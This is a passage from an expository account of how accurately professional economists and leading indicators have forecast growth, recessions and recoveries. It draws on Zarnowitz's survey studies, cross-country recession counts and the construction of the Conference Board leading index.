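| | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–83 | Within two quarters of a turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| DRI | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Wharton | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
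| VAR | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The large models were clearly more accurate in the early 1970s, but by the early 1980s a small mechanical model, a vector autoregression (VAR), beat two of the three. The VAR had the benefit of revised data, though Zarnowitz cites some evidence that this did not distort the result. It also did better against its rivals at longer horizons. Across all the variables, it beat them in 24 percent of comparisons at one quarter ahead and 42 percent at six quarters.

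Litterman's BVAR is a fairer test because he issued its forecasts in real time from 1980. The next table compares its forecasts for 1980–85 with those of the model firms and the median forecast from the NBER-ASA survey (now the SPF).

| | Real growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| DRI | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Wharton | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| NBER-ASA survey | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| BVAR | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The BVAR was the best at forecasting growth and the worst at forecasting inflation, but its lead on growth did not last. It predicted growth of 3.7 percent over 1985, and actual growth was 2.9 percent. Most other forecasters predicted lower growth and were closer.

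In 1992, when some large banks and industrial companies were cutting or closing their economics departments, Zarnowitz's *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?* set out to judge forecasters by the standards they had achieved in competition with one another and with simpler methods. Their average errors were 1.2 percentage points for real growth and 1.0 for inflation. They were more accurate than the naive models, but only slightly more accurate than vector autoregressions (VARs). Near turning points, the Bayesian VAR was often more accurate than the econometric firms.

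Allen Sinai, who commented on the paper, complained that he could not tell what Zarnowitz had concluded about accuracy. The complaint is partly fair, because Zarnowitz had shown that forecasters were better than simple rules but poor at turning points, and whether that counts as failure depends on what the forecasts are for. Sinai added that forecasters will always understate upswings and downswings, because the data are seasonally adjusted, the models smooth them further, and the forecasters then smooth the results.

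Neither structural models nor simple autoregressions ever proved decisively better at forecasting. Economists later built a new generation of structural models, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. According to *When Economics Failed* (2017), a column in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, very simple autoregressions did better than DSGE models in as many comparisons as they did worse.

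### Twenty-two years of one survey

Much of this evidence came from short records of a few famous forecasters, any of whom might have been lucky. The NBER-ASA survey provided better evidence because it had run for 86 consecutive quarters by early 1990. Zarnowitz, who had been responsible for reporting on it throughout, analysed the whole record with Phillip Braun.

Zarnowitz and Braun kept 111 of the 159 forecasters, those who had answered at least ten surveys. Most worked in manufacturing, finance or consulting, and only about 7 percent were academics. Zarnowitz and Braun calculated separate error statistics for each person, variable and horizon, using more than 17,000 series of forecasts.

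The table gives the root mean squared errors for real GNP. Each row covers the total change from the last quarter with published data, so the figures are not annual rates. The last column gives the error from always forecasting the average growth of the whole period, which forecasters could not have known in advance.

| Change up to | Average panellist | Group average | Always forecasting average growth |
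|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| One quarter ahead | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1.77 |
| Two quarters ahead | 2.08 | 1.61 | 2.40 |
| Three quarters ahead | 2.74 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| Four quarters ahead | 3.38 | 2.47 | 3.45 |

Each row of the table adds another quarter's error, so errors would grow down the table even if distant quarters were no harder to forecast. It is more informative to compare them with the last column, which shows the error from forecasting average growth. The average panellist's error was 17 percent smaller than this benchmark for the current quarter, but only 2 percent smaller four quarters ahead. The benchmark is demanding, because nobody could have known the average in advance. The group average forecast kept more of its advantage, which fell from 38 to 28 percent.

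Zarnowitz and Braun also found no trend in accuracy. The median panellist's error in forecasting growth up to four quarters ahead fell from 3.13 points in the survey's first eleven years to 2.84 in the rest, while the error for the current quarter rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Large errors were again bunched together. Panellists greatly overestimated growth in 1969–70, 1973–74 and 1981–82, underestimated it in the recoveries, and made larger errors in bad times than in good ones.

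### Why the average beats most of its members

The group average was more accurate than about three-quarters of the people in it. The median panellist's error was typically 10 to 20 percent larger, and the worst panellists' errors were several times as large. Part of this is arithmetic. For any set of forecasts of the same number:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group average + variance of the members' forecasts

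The variance cannot be negative, so the squared error of the group average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. If two forecasters predict growth of 1 and 3 percent, and growth turns out to be 2.5 percent, their squared errors average 1.25. The group forecast of 2 percent has a squared error of 0.25, because one forecaster was too low and the other too high.

Now suppose the economy shrinks by 2 percent. The members' squared errors average 17, and the group forecast's is 16. Averaging removes only 6 percent of the squared error here, compared with 80 percent in the first case. It takes almost no effort, but it can cancel only the mistakes that forecasters do not share, so it helps less when everyone misses the same downturn. Zarnowitz and Braun's charts include quarters in which the outcome was above or below every forecast in the survey, so no average of those forecasts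 could have been right.

The identity guarantees only that the group forecast is more accurate than its members are on average, not that it beats most of them. Zarnowitz and Braun found in the data that it beat three-quarters of them on real growth, inflation, unemployment and housing starts.

In 1979, Zarnowitz judged users' search for the best forecaster to be "about as promising as the search for the philosophers' stone". Well-known forecasters see the same data and news, talk to one another and adjust their models in similar ways. In *On Short-Term Predictions of General Economic Conditions*, Zarnowitz (1992) estimated that perhaps 200 to 250 people regularly produced macroeconomic forecasts in the United States. He found that the surveys' average forecasts were about as accurate as those from the government and from econometric models.

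In their 1993 study, Zarnowitz and Braun tested this for individual forecasters. They ranked the panellists in every survey on a scale up to 100, where low numbers are best. A typical forecaster's rank had a standard deviation of 28 over time, compared with about 29 if the ranks had been random.

Over many surveys, though, some differences between forecasters remained. The best quarter of panellists had average ranks in the 30s and 40s, the middle half between about 47 and 59, and the worst quarter from around 60 to nearly 100. People who were poor at forecasting one variable tended to be poor at others. Past records are therefore more useful for identifying forecasters to ignore than for choosing one to follow, since even the best quarter were far from reliable.

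### Rivals or complements?

Zarnowitz and Braun ended by comparing the survey with the models again. The results depended heavily on how much data the models had on the quarter in which panellists filled in the survey. Panellists did not yet have official GNP figures for that quarter, but they had monthly data and news. Zarnowitz and Braun ran the comparison once with no data on that quarter in the time-series models and once with its actual figures. The errors below are averages over the five horizons.

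| | Real growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's group average | 1.58 | 1.21 |
| University of Michigan's econometric model | 1.87 | 1.42 |
| Zarnowitz and Braun's BVAR, current quarter unknown | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| The same, current quarter known | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| Sims's model, current quarter unknown | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| The same, current quarter known | 1.41 | 0.66 |

The survey forecast growth more accurately than both time-series models when the models had no data for the current quarter, but less accurately when they were given the exact figures for it. The second comparison favours the models because it counts their error for the current quarter as zero. Without that quarter, the average errors for growth are nearly the same, at 1.75 points for the BVAR and 1.81 for the survey. Both models also used revised data that no panellist had. Much of the panel's apparent skill at forecasting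 growth thus came from knowing more about the present, as Stark's results also suggest.

Zarnowitz had already argued in 1986 that these methods were "essentially complements, not competitors or substitutes", because each does a different job. Time-series models use a series' past values to predict its future ones. Econometric models estimate the relationships that theory suggests. Surveys of firms' and households' intentions capture plans already made, such as approved investment in new plant. Cyclical indicators, which he studied for decades, signal and confirm turning points. Zarnowitz proposed building the surveys and indicators into the models, and using time-series methods to predict the models' leftover errors, which are often not random.

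Working forecasters had reached the same view without the theory. More than 70 percent of NBER-ASA panellists used an "informal GNP model", the survey's term for forecasting the parts of GNP separately and reconciling them by judgement. Most combined this with leading indicators, surveys of intentions or an econometric model. The method they ranked first had little to do with how accurate their forecasts were.

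The evidence that combining methods would predict more recessions was weaker. Zarnowitz and Braun's BVAR, which included the leading index and a short-term interest rate, forecast real growth relatively well. They took this as a hint that panellists should pay more attention to both variables. They left it to future research to test combining the best panellists' forecasts with those from very different models.

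## How often have professional forecasters seen recessions coming?

Zarnowitz's evidence came from a handful of American recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) offers the largest count across countries. It compares the average forecasts that Consensus Economics published for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with actual growth. It defines a recession as a year in which real GDP fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or about one in eight. For 148 of those 153 recessions, the average forecast in April of the year before was for growth.

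| Forecast made in | Recessions missed, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Recession forecasts that came true | Recessions the IMF missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 5 of 13 | 147 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 14 of 32 | 136 |
| April of the year itself | 69 | 27 | 84 of 111 | 72 |
| October of the year itself | 35 | 33 | 118 of 151 | 40 |

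Most of the improvement came between October of the year before the recession and April of the recession year. Even in October of the recession year, forecasters expected growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

Forecasters raised few early false alarms because they hardly ever predicted a recession that far ahead. Their April forecasts for the next year got the direction of GDP right in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88.1 percent. Always predicting no recession would have been right in 1,153 cases, or 88.3 percent. The October forecasts caught nine more recessions but raised ten more false alarms, so they were no more accurate overall. Peirce's score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.03 for the April forecasts and rises to 0.53 a year later.

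The errors were also large. Growth in recession years fell short of the previous April's forecast by 5.9 percentage points on average, 4.7 in advanced economies and 7.4 in emerging ones. For forecasts made in October of the recession year, the shortfall was only 0.4 points.

The 153 recessions were not all separate tests, since 40 of them happened in 2009, when one financial crisis hit most of the world. But the forecasters' poor record is not due to the crisis alone, because their April forecasts missed all 70 of the recessions before 2008.

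Requiring a growth forecast below zero is also a strict test. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that GDP will fall by 2 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will grow by 3 percent. The weighted average is growth of 1.5 percent, so a forecaster who reported it would "miss" the recession despite having seen a substantial risk of one. Forecasters did sense some trouble, since in 134 of the 153 cases they lowered their growth forecasts between April and October of the year before, though by far too little.

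The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better, as the last column shows. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private forecasters. In October forecasts for the next year, the private consensus was more accurate for 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of them.

### Do other counts agree?

Loungani had reached much the same result in 2001, using data up to 1999, and concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". Loungani and Trehan (2002) report in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* that for 70 of 72 recession years, the consensus forecast in April of the previous year was for growth. The two exceptions were Russia and Ukraine in 1996, whose economies had already been shrinking.

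Forecasters had more warning than usual of the global crisis, because American mortgage lenders were in trouble by early 2007, but it did not help them. Ahir and Loungani (2014), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, counted 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009 and found that forecasters had predicted none of them by September of the year before. In September 2009, with the world economy in obvious difficulty, forecasters predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and were right about three. The recessions of 2011 and 2012 again came largely as a surprise.

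All these counts use calendar years, which can hide a short recession. The 2001 American recession, for example, is not among the 153, because GDP was higher for the year as a whole than in 2000. In a 2013 paper, Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa dated recessions from quarterly data instead, and according to Ahir and Loungani the result was the same.

In *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, a set of slides on the same research, Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa also tested whether disagreement among forecasters warns of a recession when their average forecast does not. Such a signal would be useful because anyone can measure disagreement on the day of the survey. They found that disagreement rises during recessions but not before them. In advanced economies, forecasters agreed slightly more than usual in the last three months before a recession.

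Recessions that follow a banking crisis are even harder to forecast. Loungani and Tamirisa (2009), who studied 78 economies, found an average shortfall of 3.0 points for these recessions in advanced economies, compared with 1.3 for all recessions there. The 3.0 figure is based on only five banking crises, but the 26 in poorer economies also had a larger average shortfall, 6.2 points compared with 4.6 for all recessions in those economies.

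### Slow revisions and missed booms

If forecasters use all the news they have, their next revision should be unpredictable. An and colleagues tested this by comparing successive revisions to the forecast for the same year. When the consensus fell by one point between October and April, it typically fell by another 0.35 points by the following October. The figure for the IMF was 0.21. Forecasters were therefore adjusting too slowly, and a user could have improved on their forecasts by assuming that a further cut would follow the first.

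Slow adjustment does not explain much of the failure in recessions, although the evidence is mixed. An and colleagues found that in recession years one cut to the growth forecast no longer reliably predicted the next, yet the consensus fell by well over a percentage point between April and October. Loungani and Tamirisa did find slow adjustment in recessions, using an earlier sample and a different definition.

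Forecasters also miss booms. An and colleagues identified 175 cases in which a country's annual growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. Early forecasts for those years were again close to average growth, and even forecasts made in December of the boom year were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Forecasters seem to have trouble predicting any large departure from normal growth.

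### American recessions from 1973 to 2001

The American record is more detailed and shows that forecasters went wrong in different ways. For *Chronology of the Last Six Recessions*, Makridakis (1982) went through business magazines and forecasting newsletters to see what economists had published before and during each downturn. He found some talk of trouble early in 1973, which faded when the economy did well. The economy peaked that November. Forecasters then predicted a recession for early 1974, softened this to a slowdown with an upturn by the end of the year, and were still arguing in the third quarter about whether a recession was coming.

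In November 1973, the University of Michigan's forecasting group, RSQE, expected real GNP to rise by $19.3 billion in 1974, according to its *Review of Past Real GNP Forecasts 1953-1990*. It lowered the forecast to a rise of $4.5 billion in March 1974 and to a fall of $9.6 billion in August. Real GNP fell by $18.0 billion that year.

Economists did expect the next recession, which followed the business-cycle peak of January 1980, but they expected it much too early. In the summer of 1978, many thought a slowdown or mild recession would start by the end of the year. The forecasts Makridakis lists for the fourth quarter averaged 2.5 percent growth, but the economy grew at 5.6 percent. In September 1979 the Treasury Secretary, William Miller, announced that the country was halfway through a recession, but GNP turned out to have grown at 3.1 percent that quarter.

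RSQE's forecast for 1980 was a rare success. In November 1979 it predicted that GNP would fall by $3.6 billion, and it fell by $4.4 billion. But the group's next forecast, made after the recession had begun, was for a rise of $4.5 billion, and in August it predicted a fall of $19.7 billion. A firm that had acted on the common view in 1978 would have cut back about a year and a half too soon.

By December 1980 some forecasters thought the recession was over and expected slow growth in 1981, while others expected a "W", with the worst still to come. The second group was closer, since a longer recession began in July 1981, but most forecasters missed its start. The quarterly survey panel did not predict a lasting decline until November. RSQE was then still forecasting that GNP would rise by $16.9 billion in 1982, but by March it had changed this to a small fall.

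Forecasters gave hardly any warning before the July 1990 peak. Loungani and Trehan report that the consensus in January 1990 was for 2.5 percent growth in 1991, and that it stayed above 2 percent until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. That month the SPF put the chance of a fall in GDP in the next quarter at only 17.9 percent. Three months later the figure was 41.5 percent, according to *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, a column by Rekenthaler for the investment research firm Morningstar.

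The Federal Reserve was no quicker. In late August 1990 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told colleagues that anyone who thought a recession had already begun was "reasonably certain to be wrong", but one had begun a month earlier. This was only one policymaker's remark, but Ahir and Loungani cite work by Sinclair, Joutz and Stekler showing that the Fed staff's forecasts also missed turning points.

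The SPF panel came closest to a timely warning in 2001. In February, a month before the peak, it put the chance of a fall in GDP in the next quarter at 32 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*. That was high by the panel's standards, but panellists still thought growth about twice as likely as decline. Loungani and Trehan, writing a year later, say that almost no forecaster predicted the recession. They partly excuse the forecasters because GDP might not have fallen without the attacks of September 11. That excuse looks weaker now, because the economy peaked six months before the attacks and revised figures show GDP already falling in the first quarter.

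### The recession of 2007–09

At the start of 2007, three or four quarters before the peak, Fed policymakers, the White House and the private forecasters surveyed by Blue Chip and the SPF all expected GDP to grow by between 2.9 and 3.1 percent in 2008 (Gavin 2007, *Economic Forecasts*). GDP fell by 0.3 percent in 2008. In March 2007 the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

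By December, the month of the peak, Fed staff had become much gloomier but still did not expect a recession. They forecast 1.3 percent growth over the four quarters of 2008. HuffPost's *Fed Admitted Ignorance, Underplayed Severity Of Situation Just Ahead Of Massive Crisis* quotes the transcripts, in which David Stockton, who led the staff's forecasting, summarized the forecast: "Despite all the financial turmoil, the economy avoids recession." On 9 January, in a memo for a *Telephone Conference Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*, Stockton (2008) lowered the forecast to 1.0 percent. On current figures, GDP fell about 2.5 percent over those four quarters.

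Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were more pessimistic. In a briefing that month, they raised their estimate of the chance of recession "considerably" and put more weight on the possibility of a recession worse than those of 1990–91 and 2001 (New York Fed, 2008).

The SPF panel's next survey came out in February 2008, two months after the peak. Panellists cut their forecast for first-quarter growth from 2.2 to 0.7 percent and expected 1.3 percent in the second quarter. They put the chance of a fall in GDP at 47 percent for the first quarter and 43 percent for the second, according to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*. The news story *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession* quotes the survey report as stating that "the forecasters are not predicting a contraction", and adds that Goldman Sachs and UBS thought one had already started. The growth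 forecasts alone suggested a slowdown, but the panel put the chance of a contraction in each quarter at nearly even.

The best month-by-month record comes from a *Wall Street Journal* panel of 50 to 60 business economists, who answer at the start of each month. Stekler and Talwar (2011) analysed this panel in *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*. The last column of the table gives GDP growth according to the December 2025 figures.

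| Survey | Average chance of a recession within 12 months | Economists expecting GDP to fall in the current quarter | Growth in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 38.0% | 3 | +2.5 |
| March 2008 | 64.5% | 28 | −1.7 |
| April 2008 | 70.9% | 30 | +2.4 |
| June 2008 | 60.8% | 15 | +2.4 |
| September 2008 | 60.2% | 3 | −2.1 |
| October 2008 | 89.3% | 46 | −8.5 |

The average probability was 22.9 percent in February 2007. It passed 50 percent in March 2008, three months after the peak. Zarnowitz and Moore had found the same average delay in earlier recessions.

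Over the summer of 2008 the economists became less worried about a recession, because the first GDP estimates for early 2008 showed growth and tax rebates had probably lifted spending in the spring. In early September, with less than a month of the third quarter left, only three of them expected GDP to fall that quarter. It fell at a rate of 2.1 percent. On average, the panel forecast growth of 0.6 percent for the fourth quarter.

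The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September. In October the panel's forecast for the fourth quarter dropped to −1.2 percent, in November to −3.0 and in December to −4.3. The official estimate three months after the quarter ended was a fall of more than 6 percent. Forecasters recognised the downturn quickly but kept underestimating its depth, even when the quarter was almost over.

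Stekler and Talwar found much the same in the minutes of the Fed's meetings. In March 2008 the staff expected GDP to decline in the first half of the year and then grow slowly. They did not predict a longer decline until the end of October, when they expected it to last into the middle of 2009. Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* notes that in mid-December the staff expected unemployment to peak at 8.2 percent. It reached 10 percent the following October.

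The misleading GDP figures explain some of this. But Stekler and Talwar point out that other indicators had been falling since December 2007, house prices were still collapsing, and the strain on banks was obvious. They suspect that many economists expected another mild recession like the one in 2001, or none at all, as after the 1987 stock market crash.

### Why 2020 is a special case

A new virus and the closures that governments and businesses ordered in March caused the two-month recession of 2020. Economic data could not have revealed either in advance. The whole recession fell between the SPF's February and May surveys.

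Counting 2020 as a missed recession is right when measuring how often forecasts leave their users unprepared. It is much less useful for judging economists' methods, because any warning six months before the recession would have been luck, and recognising it took no skill once the pandemic closures began.

### The odds at short and long range

Growth forecasts don't show how uncertain a forecaster is, so the SPF's probabilities are a fairer test. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lahiri and Wang (2006) scored them from late 1968 to mid-2004, a period in which GDP fell in 20 quarters, or 14 percent of the total. Their skill score compares the panel's Brier score with that of a constant forecast of 14 percent. A skill score of 1 would be perfect, and zero means the panel did no better than the constant forecast.

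| Quarter forecast | Average probability when GDP fell | Average probability when GDP did not fall | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 56% | 14% | 0.36 |
| One ahead | 38% | 16% | 0.19 |
| Two ahead | 26% | 17% | 0.05 |
| Three ahead | 19% | 17% | 0.00 |
| Four ahead | 18% | 18% | −0.05 |

Panellists could tell fairly well whether GDP would fall in the current quarter. Four quarters ahead, they could not tell at all, and the average probability they gave to a decline was 18 percent whether or not one followed. These four-quarter forecasts still passed Lahiri and Wang's calibration tests. The problem was also hard to see in the raw Brier scores, which rose only from 0.077 for the current quarter to 0.127 for four quarters ahead.

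Lahiri and Wang (2012) rated the panel's calibration less favorably in the published version of the paper, *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies*, but kept the main result that the panel has skill only up to two quarters ahead. Growth forecasts a year ahead give even less warning of recessions. Research at George Washington University found that the panel's average forecast for growth one year ahead was never negative between 1968 and 2019.

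The benchmark again uses an average that nobody knew in advance. But this gives it the same advantage at every horizon, so it cannot explain why the panel's skill disappears as the horizon lengthens. Three and four quarters ahead is also when economists who favour the yield spread expect it to be most useful.

The survey panel's odds of a fall in GDP in the most distant quarter have usually been near 20 percent, in good times and bad. In March 2026 they were 23.6 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for the nearest quarter, according to EconomicGreenfield's blog post *Philadelphia Fed* (2026). The higher figure for the distant quarter doesn't show that panellists saw trouble building.

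Rekenthaler turned the probabilities into an alarm that goes off when the panel puts the chance of a fall in the next quarter above 30 percent. It went off in ten separate episodes between 1968 and 2024. Eight of these were recessions, and the other two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. In most of the eight, the alarm first went off after the recession had started. A threshold of 20 percent would have given earlier warning in 1980 and 2007, but also several more false alarms.

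### Are recoveries easier to forecast?

Forecasters predict recoveries much better than recessions. Loungani and Trehan report that, for 26 industrial countries, the consensus forecast in April of the year before a recovery was for growth of 2.1 percent, and actual growth averaged 2.0 percent. Forecasts made equally far ahead of recession years were too high by 3.5 percentage points. Loungani and Tamirisa also found that forecast errors in recessions were about five and a half times as large as in recoveries in advanced economies, and about two and a half times as large in other economies.

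Forecasters tend to predict close to normal growth for the next year, whatever is happening now. Because most recessions last less than a year, that forecast is usually right when made during a recession and wrong when made just before one. Its accuracy during recessions is therefore little evidence of skill.

The British recession of 1991–92 lasted longer than usual, and throughout 1991 forecasters expected 1992 to be a normal year. They did not accept that the recession would continue until the middle of 1992. Forecasters who knew how to recognise the conditions for a recovery should have noticed that these were missing. Loungani and Trehan found similar errors in other long recessions, though there were few such recessions.

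Forecasters have sometimes timed a recovery well. In February 2009, during the worst of the crisis, SPF panellists expected GDP to fall for two more quarters and then start to recover (Philadelphia Fed, *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market*, 2009). The trough came in June, as they had predicted. Three months earlier, however, the same panel had wrongly expected growth to resume in the second quarter.

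The strength of a recovery is harder to forecast than its timing. Makridakis found that forecasters expected an average recovery in 1975, but it was very strong. Stekler and Talwar found that forecasters underestimated growth in the second half of 2009. In emerging economies, errors were three and a half times as large for the fastest recoveries as for the slowest, while advanced economies showed no such difference.

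### The record since 2023

Recent forecasts have been good, except that many economists predicted a recession for 2023 that never came. Gascon and Martorana (2024) reported in *Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* that forecasters in December 2024 expected the American economy to grow by 2.1 percent in 2025. A year later, Gascon (2025) judged the 2025 forecasts "rather accurate" in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*. *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, reached a similar verdict, finding that inflation matched the forecast of 2.7 percent exactly, growth was on course to be slightly above the 2.0 percent expected, and unemployment, at 4.6 percent in November, was somewhat above the forecast of 4.3 percent.

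Forecasters were more cautious about 2026. In November 2025 the SPF panel expected growth of 1.8 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026*. By the next survey it had raised this to 2.5 percent (Philadelphia Fed, *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, 2026), and third-quarter growth of 4.3 percent suggests that the original forecast was too low. The United States has not had a recession since 2020, so, based on Zarnowitz's figures for expansions, we would expect small errors like these.

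## Do leading indicators give warning in time?

Zarnowitz and Braun suspected that forecasters would have done better by paying more attention to the leading index, which combines series that tend to turn before the economy does. McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz (2003) report in *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators* that the index turned down before every American recession from 1960 to 2001, by 11 months on average. But the index also falls when no recession follows, and it can take six months or more to be sure that it has passed a peak. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but uses up most of the lead time.

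### From a list of series to an index

When the American economy fell back into recession in 1937, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked Wesley Mitchell of the NBER which statistics would best show when the recession would end. Mitchell and Arthur Burns published their list in 1938. It covered only recoveries and included the average working week, share prices, building contracts, and the production of trucks and inner tubes. Mitchell and Burns cautioned that the leads varied too much for anyone to trust a single series.

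Their colleague Geoffrey Moore extended the approach to recessions in 1950, removing inner tubes from the list and adding new orders for durable goods. In the 1960s Moore and Julius Shiskin devised a system for scoring indicators and a way to combine the best into one index, which the Commerce Department began publishing in 1968. Zarnowitz and Charlotte Boschan overhauled the list in 1975. Twenty years later the department decided to concentrate on the national accounts and handed the index to the Conference Board.

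The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* gives six tests for an indicator. An indicator should follow the business cycle closely, turn at a consistent time relative to it, have an economic reason for doing so, rest on sound data, move smoothly from month to month and be published promptly. No series fully passes all six, which is one reason to combine several.

### "Measurement without theory"

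Burns and Mitchell set out their methods in *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946). The economist Tjalling Koopmans reviewed the book the next year in "Measurement Without Theory", objecting that they had collected regularities without a model of how firms and households behave. Without such a model, it is hard to tell a lasting relationship from a coincidence, or to know whether a relationship will survive a change in policy.

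Zarnowitz and Moore (1983), in *Sequential Signals of Recession and Recovery*, give the usual explanation for why some indicators turn before the economy does. Firms make the decisions that are easiest to reverse first, so they shorten working hours before they lay people off. Orders for machinery come before its production, and building permits come before construction. The main theories of the cycle each have matching indicators: orders and contracts for theories based on investment, money and credit for monetary theories, and profits and share prices for theories based on costs. No single theory explains every recession, so Zarnowitz and Moore thought it safer to use indicators from all of them.

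This explains why certain series should turn early, but not how early they will turn or how large a fall in orders leads to a recession rather than a slowdown. Users have to take those numbers from the past record, and Koopmans's objection still applies to that step.

### How the index is built

The index has had ten components since 1996. The current list dates from 2012, when the Conference Board replaced three of them and adjusted a fourth:

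- average weekly hours in manufacturing
- new claims for unemployment insurance (counted in reverse, since a rise is bad news)
- manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials
- new orders for capital goods, leaving out defence and aircraft
- an index of new orders from a survey of purchasing managers
- building permits for new private housing
- share prices (the S&P 500)
- a credit index, which replaced the money supply
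- the yield spread between ten-year Treasury bonds and the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Fed controls
- consumers' expectations of business conditions

The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* describes how it combines them. For most components, the first step is to calculate a symmetric percentage change:

change = 200 × (this month − last month) / (this month + last month)

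The ordinary formula divides by last month's figure alone, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves a series 1 percent below where it started. With the symmetric formula, equal rises and falls cancel exactly.

Share prices and permits move much more than working hours do, so the second step gives each component a weight inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its monthly changes. The weights add up to 1. The third step multiplies each change by its weight and adds the results.

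Here are invented figures for one month of an index with only three components, with standard deviations of 0.5 for hours, 5 for permits and 4 for share prices.

| Component | Last month | This month | Symmetric change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 41.0 | 40.8 | −0.49 | 0.82 | −0.40 |
| Building permits (thousands) | 1,400 | 1,330 | −5.13 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Share prices | 5,000 | 5,200 | +3.92 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
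| Sum | | | | | −0.42 |

Hours fell by only half a percent, but that is about as unusual as a 5 percent fall in permits, so the two declines count almost equally. The rise in share prices offsets one of them.

The fourth step adds a small constant to each month's change so that the leading index grows at the same average rate as the coincident index. The coincident index tracks current activity through employment, income, sales and industrial production. If the constant were 0.05, the month's change would be −0.37 percent, and an index at 100 would fall to 100 × (200 − 0.37) / (200 + 0.37), or 99.6. Real changes are often smaller. In the example in The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes*, the index rises from 105.2 to 105.26 in one month.

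The yield spread and the purchasing managers' index enter the leading index by their level instead of their change. A negative yield spread therefore pulls the leading index down every month until the spread turns positive again.

### Three falls in a row

The simplest rule for using the index treats three monthly falls in a row as a warning. The Conference Board checked this rule against the years 1959 to 2000, leaving out months when the economy was already in recession. It lists 13 runs of three or more falls. Nine of them began in the year before one of the period's six recessions, or in the month of the peak. The other four, which began in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995, count as false alarms.

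These dates make the rule look quicker than it was, because they mark the first of the three falls. The third fall came two months later, and the index came out at the time about five weeks after the end of the month. With both delays, users would have been warned before the peaks of 1960, 1969 and 1973, but after those of 1980, 1981 and 1990. They would have had an earlier warning of the 1980 peak if they had acted on the "false" alarm of November 1978, which came 14 months before it.

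Waiting for a fourth fall would have avoided two of the four false alarms but missed the recessions of 1980 and 1981 altogether.

### Depth, diffusion and duration

The first rule treats three tiny falls the same as three large ones. The Conference Board therefore prefers to judge a decline by its duration, depth and diffusion across components, which it calls the "three Ds". It measures diffusion with a diffusion index, the percentage of components that are rising. The 2001 version of the rule signals a recession when, over six months, the leading index has fallen at an annual rate of more than 3.5 percent and fewer than half of its components have risen.

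This rule signaled all six recessions between 1959 and 2000, with an average lead of five and a half months. It gave one clear false alarm, in 1966, and two borderline ones, in 1989 and 1995. The longest lead was 12 months, but in 1981 and 1990 the signal came just as the recession was starting, even without counting the time it took to publish the index.

The Conference Board says it deliberately avoided tuning the rule to get the best results, but it chose the rule knowing when the recessions had happened and has since changed the threshold. The threshold was −4.2 percent in its *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* and −4.4 percent in its *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in September* (2024). A chart of past signals drawn with today's threshold therefore doesn't show the warnings that users received at the time.

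The rule's best-known failure since then began in 2022, when it signalled a recession that did not come. The index also fell 2.1 percent in the six months to September 2025, according to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined Again in September* (2025), but no recession followed that decline either.

### Waiting for confirmation

Zarnowitz and Moore wanted a signal that a government could use to start and stop spending on public works. Congress had usually acted much too late. It passed one programme in September 1962, 19 months after the end of the recession that prompted it. In 1982 they first proposed combining the leading index with the coincident index and acting in stages.

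They measured the growth of each index by comparing the latest month with the average of the previous twelve, expressed as an annual rate. This is less erratic than comparing two single months. The thresholds were zero and 3.3 percent, which was the economy's long-run growth rate. A recession should produce three signals in order:

1. The leading index grows by less than 3.3 percent, while the coincident index is still rising.
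2. The leading index is falling, and the coincident index grows by less than 3.3 percent.
3. Both are falling.

The table shows when each signal came, in months before (−) or after (+) the peak.

| Peak | First signal | Second signal | Third signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1953 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| August 1957 | −20 | −7 | 0 |
| April 1960 | −8 | +1 | +4 |
| December 1969 | −6 | −1 | +1 |
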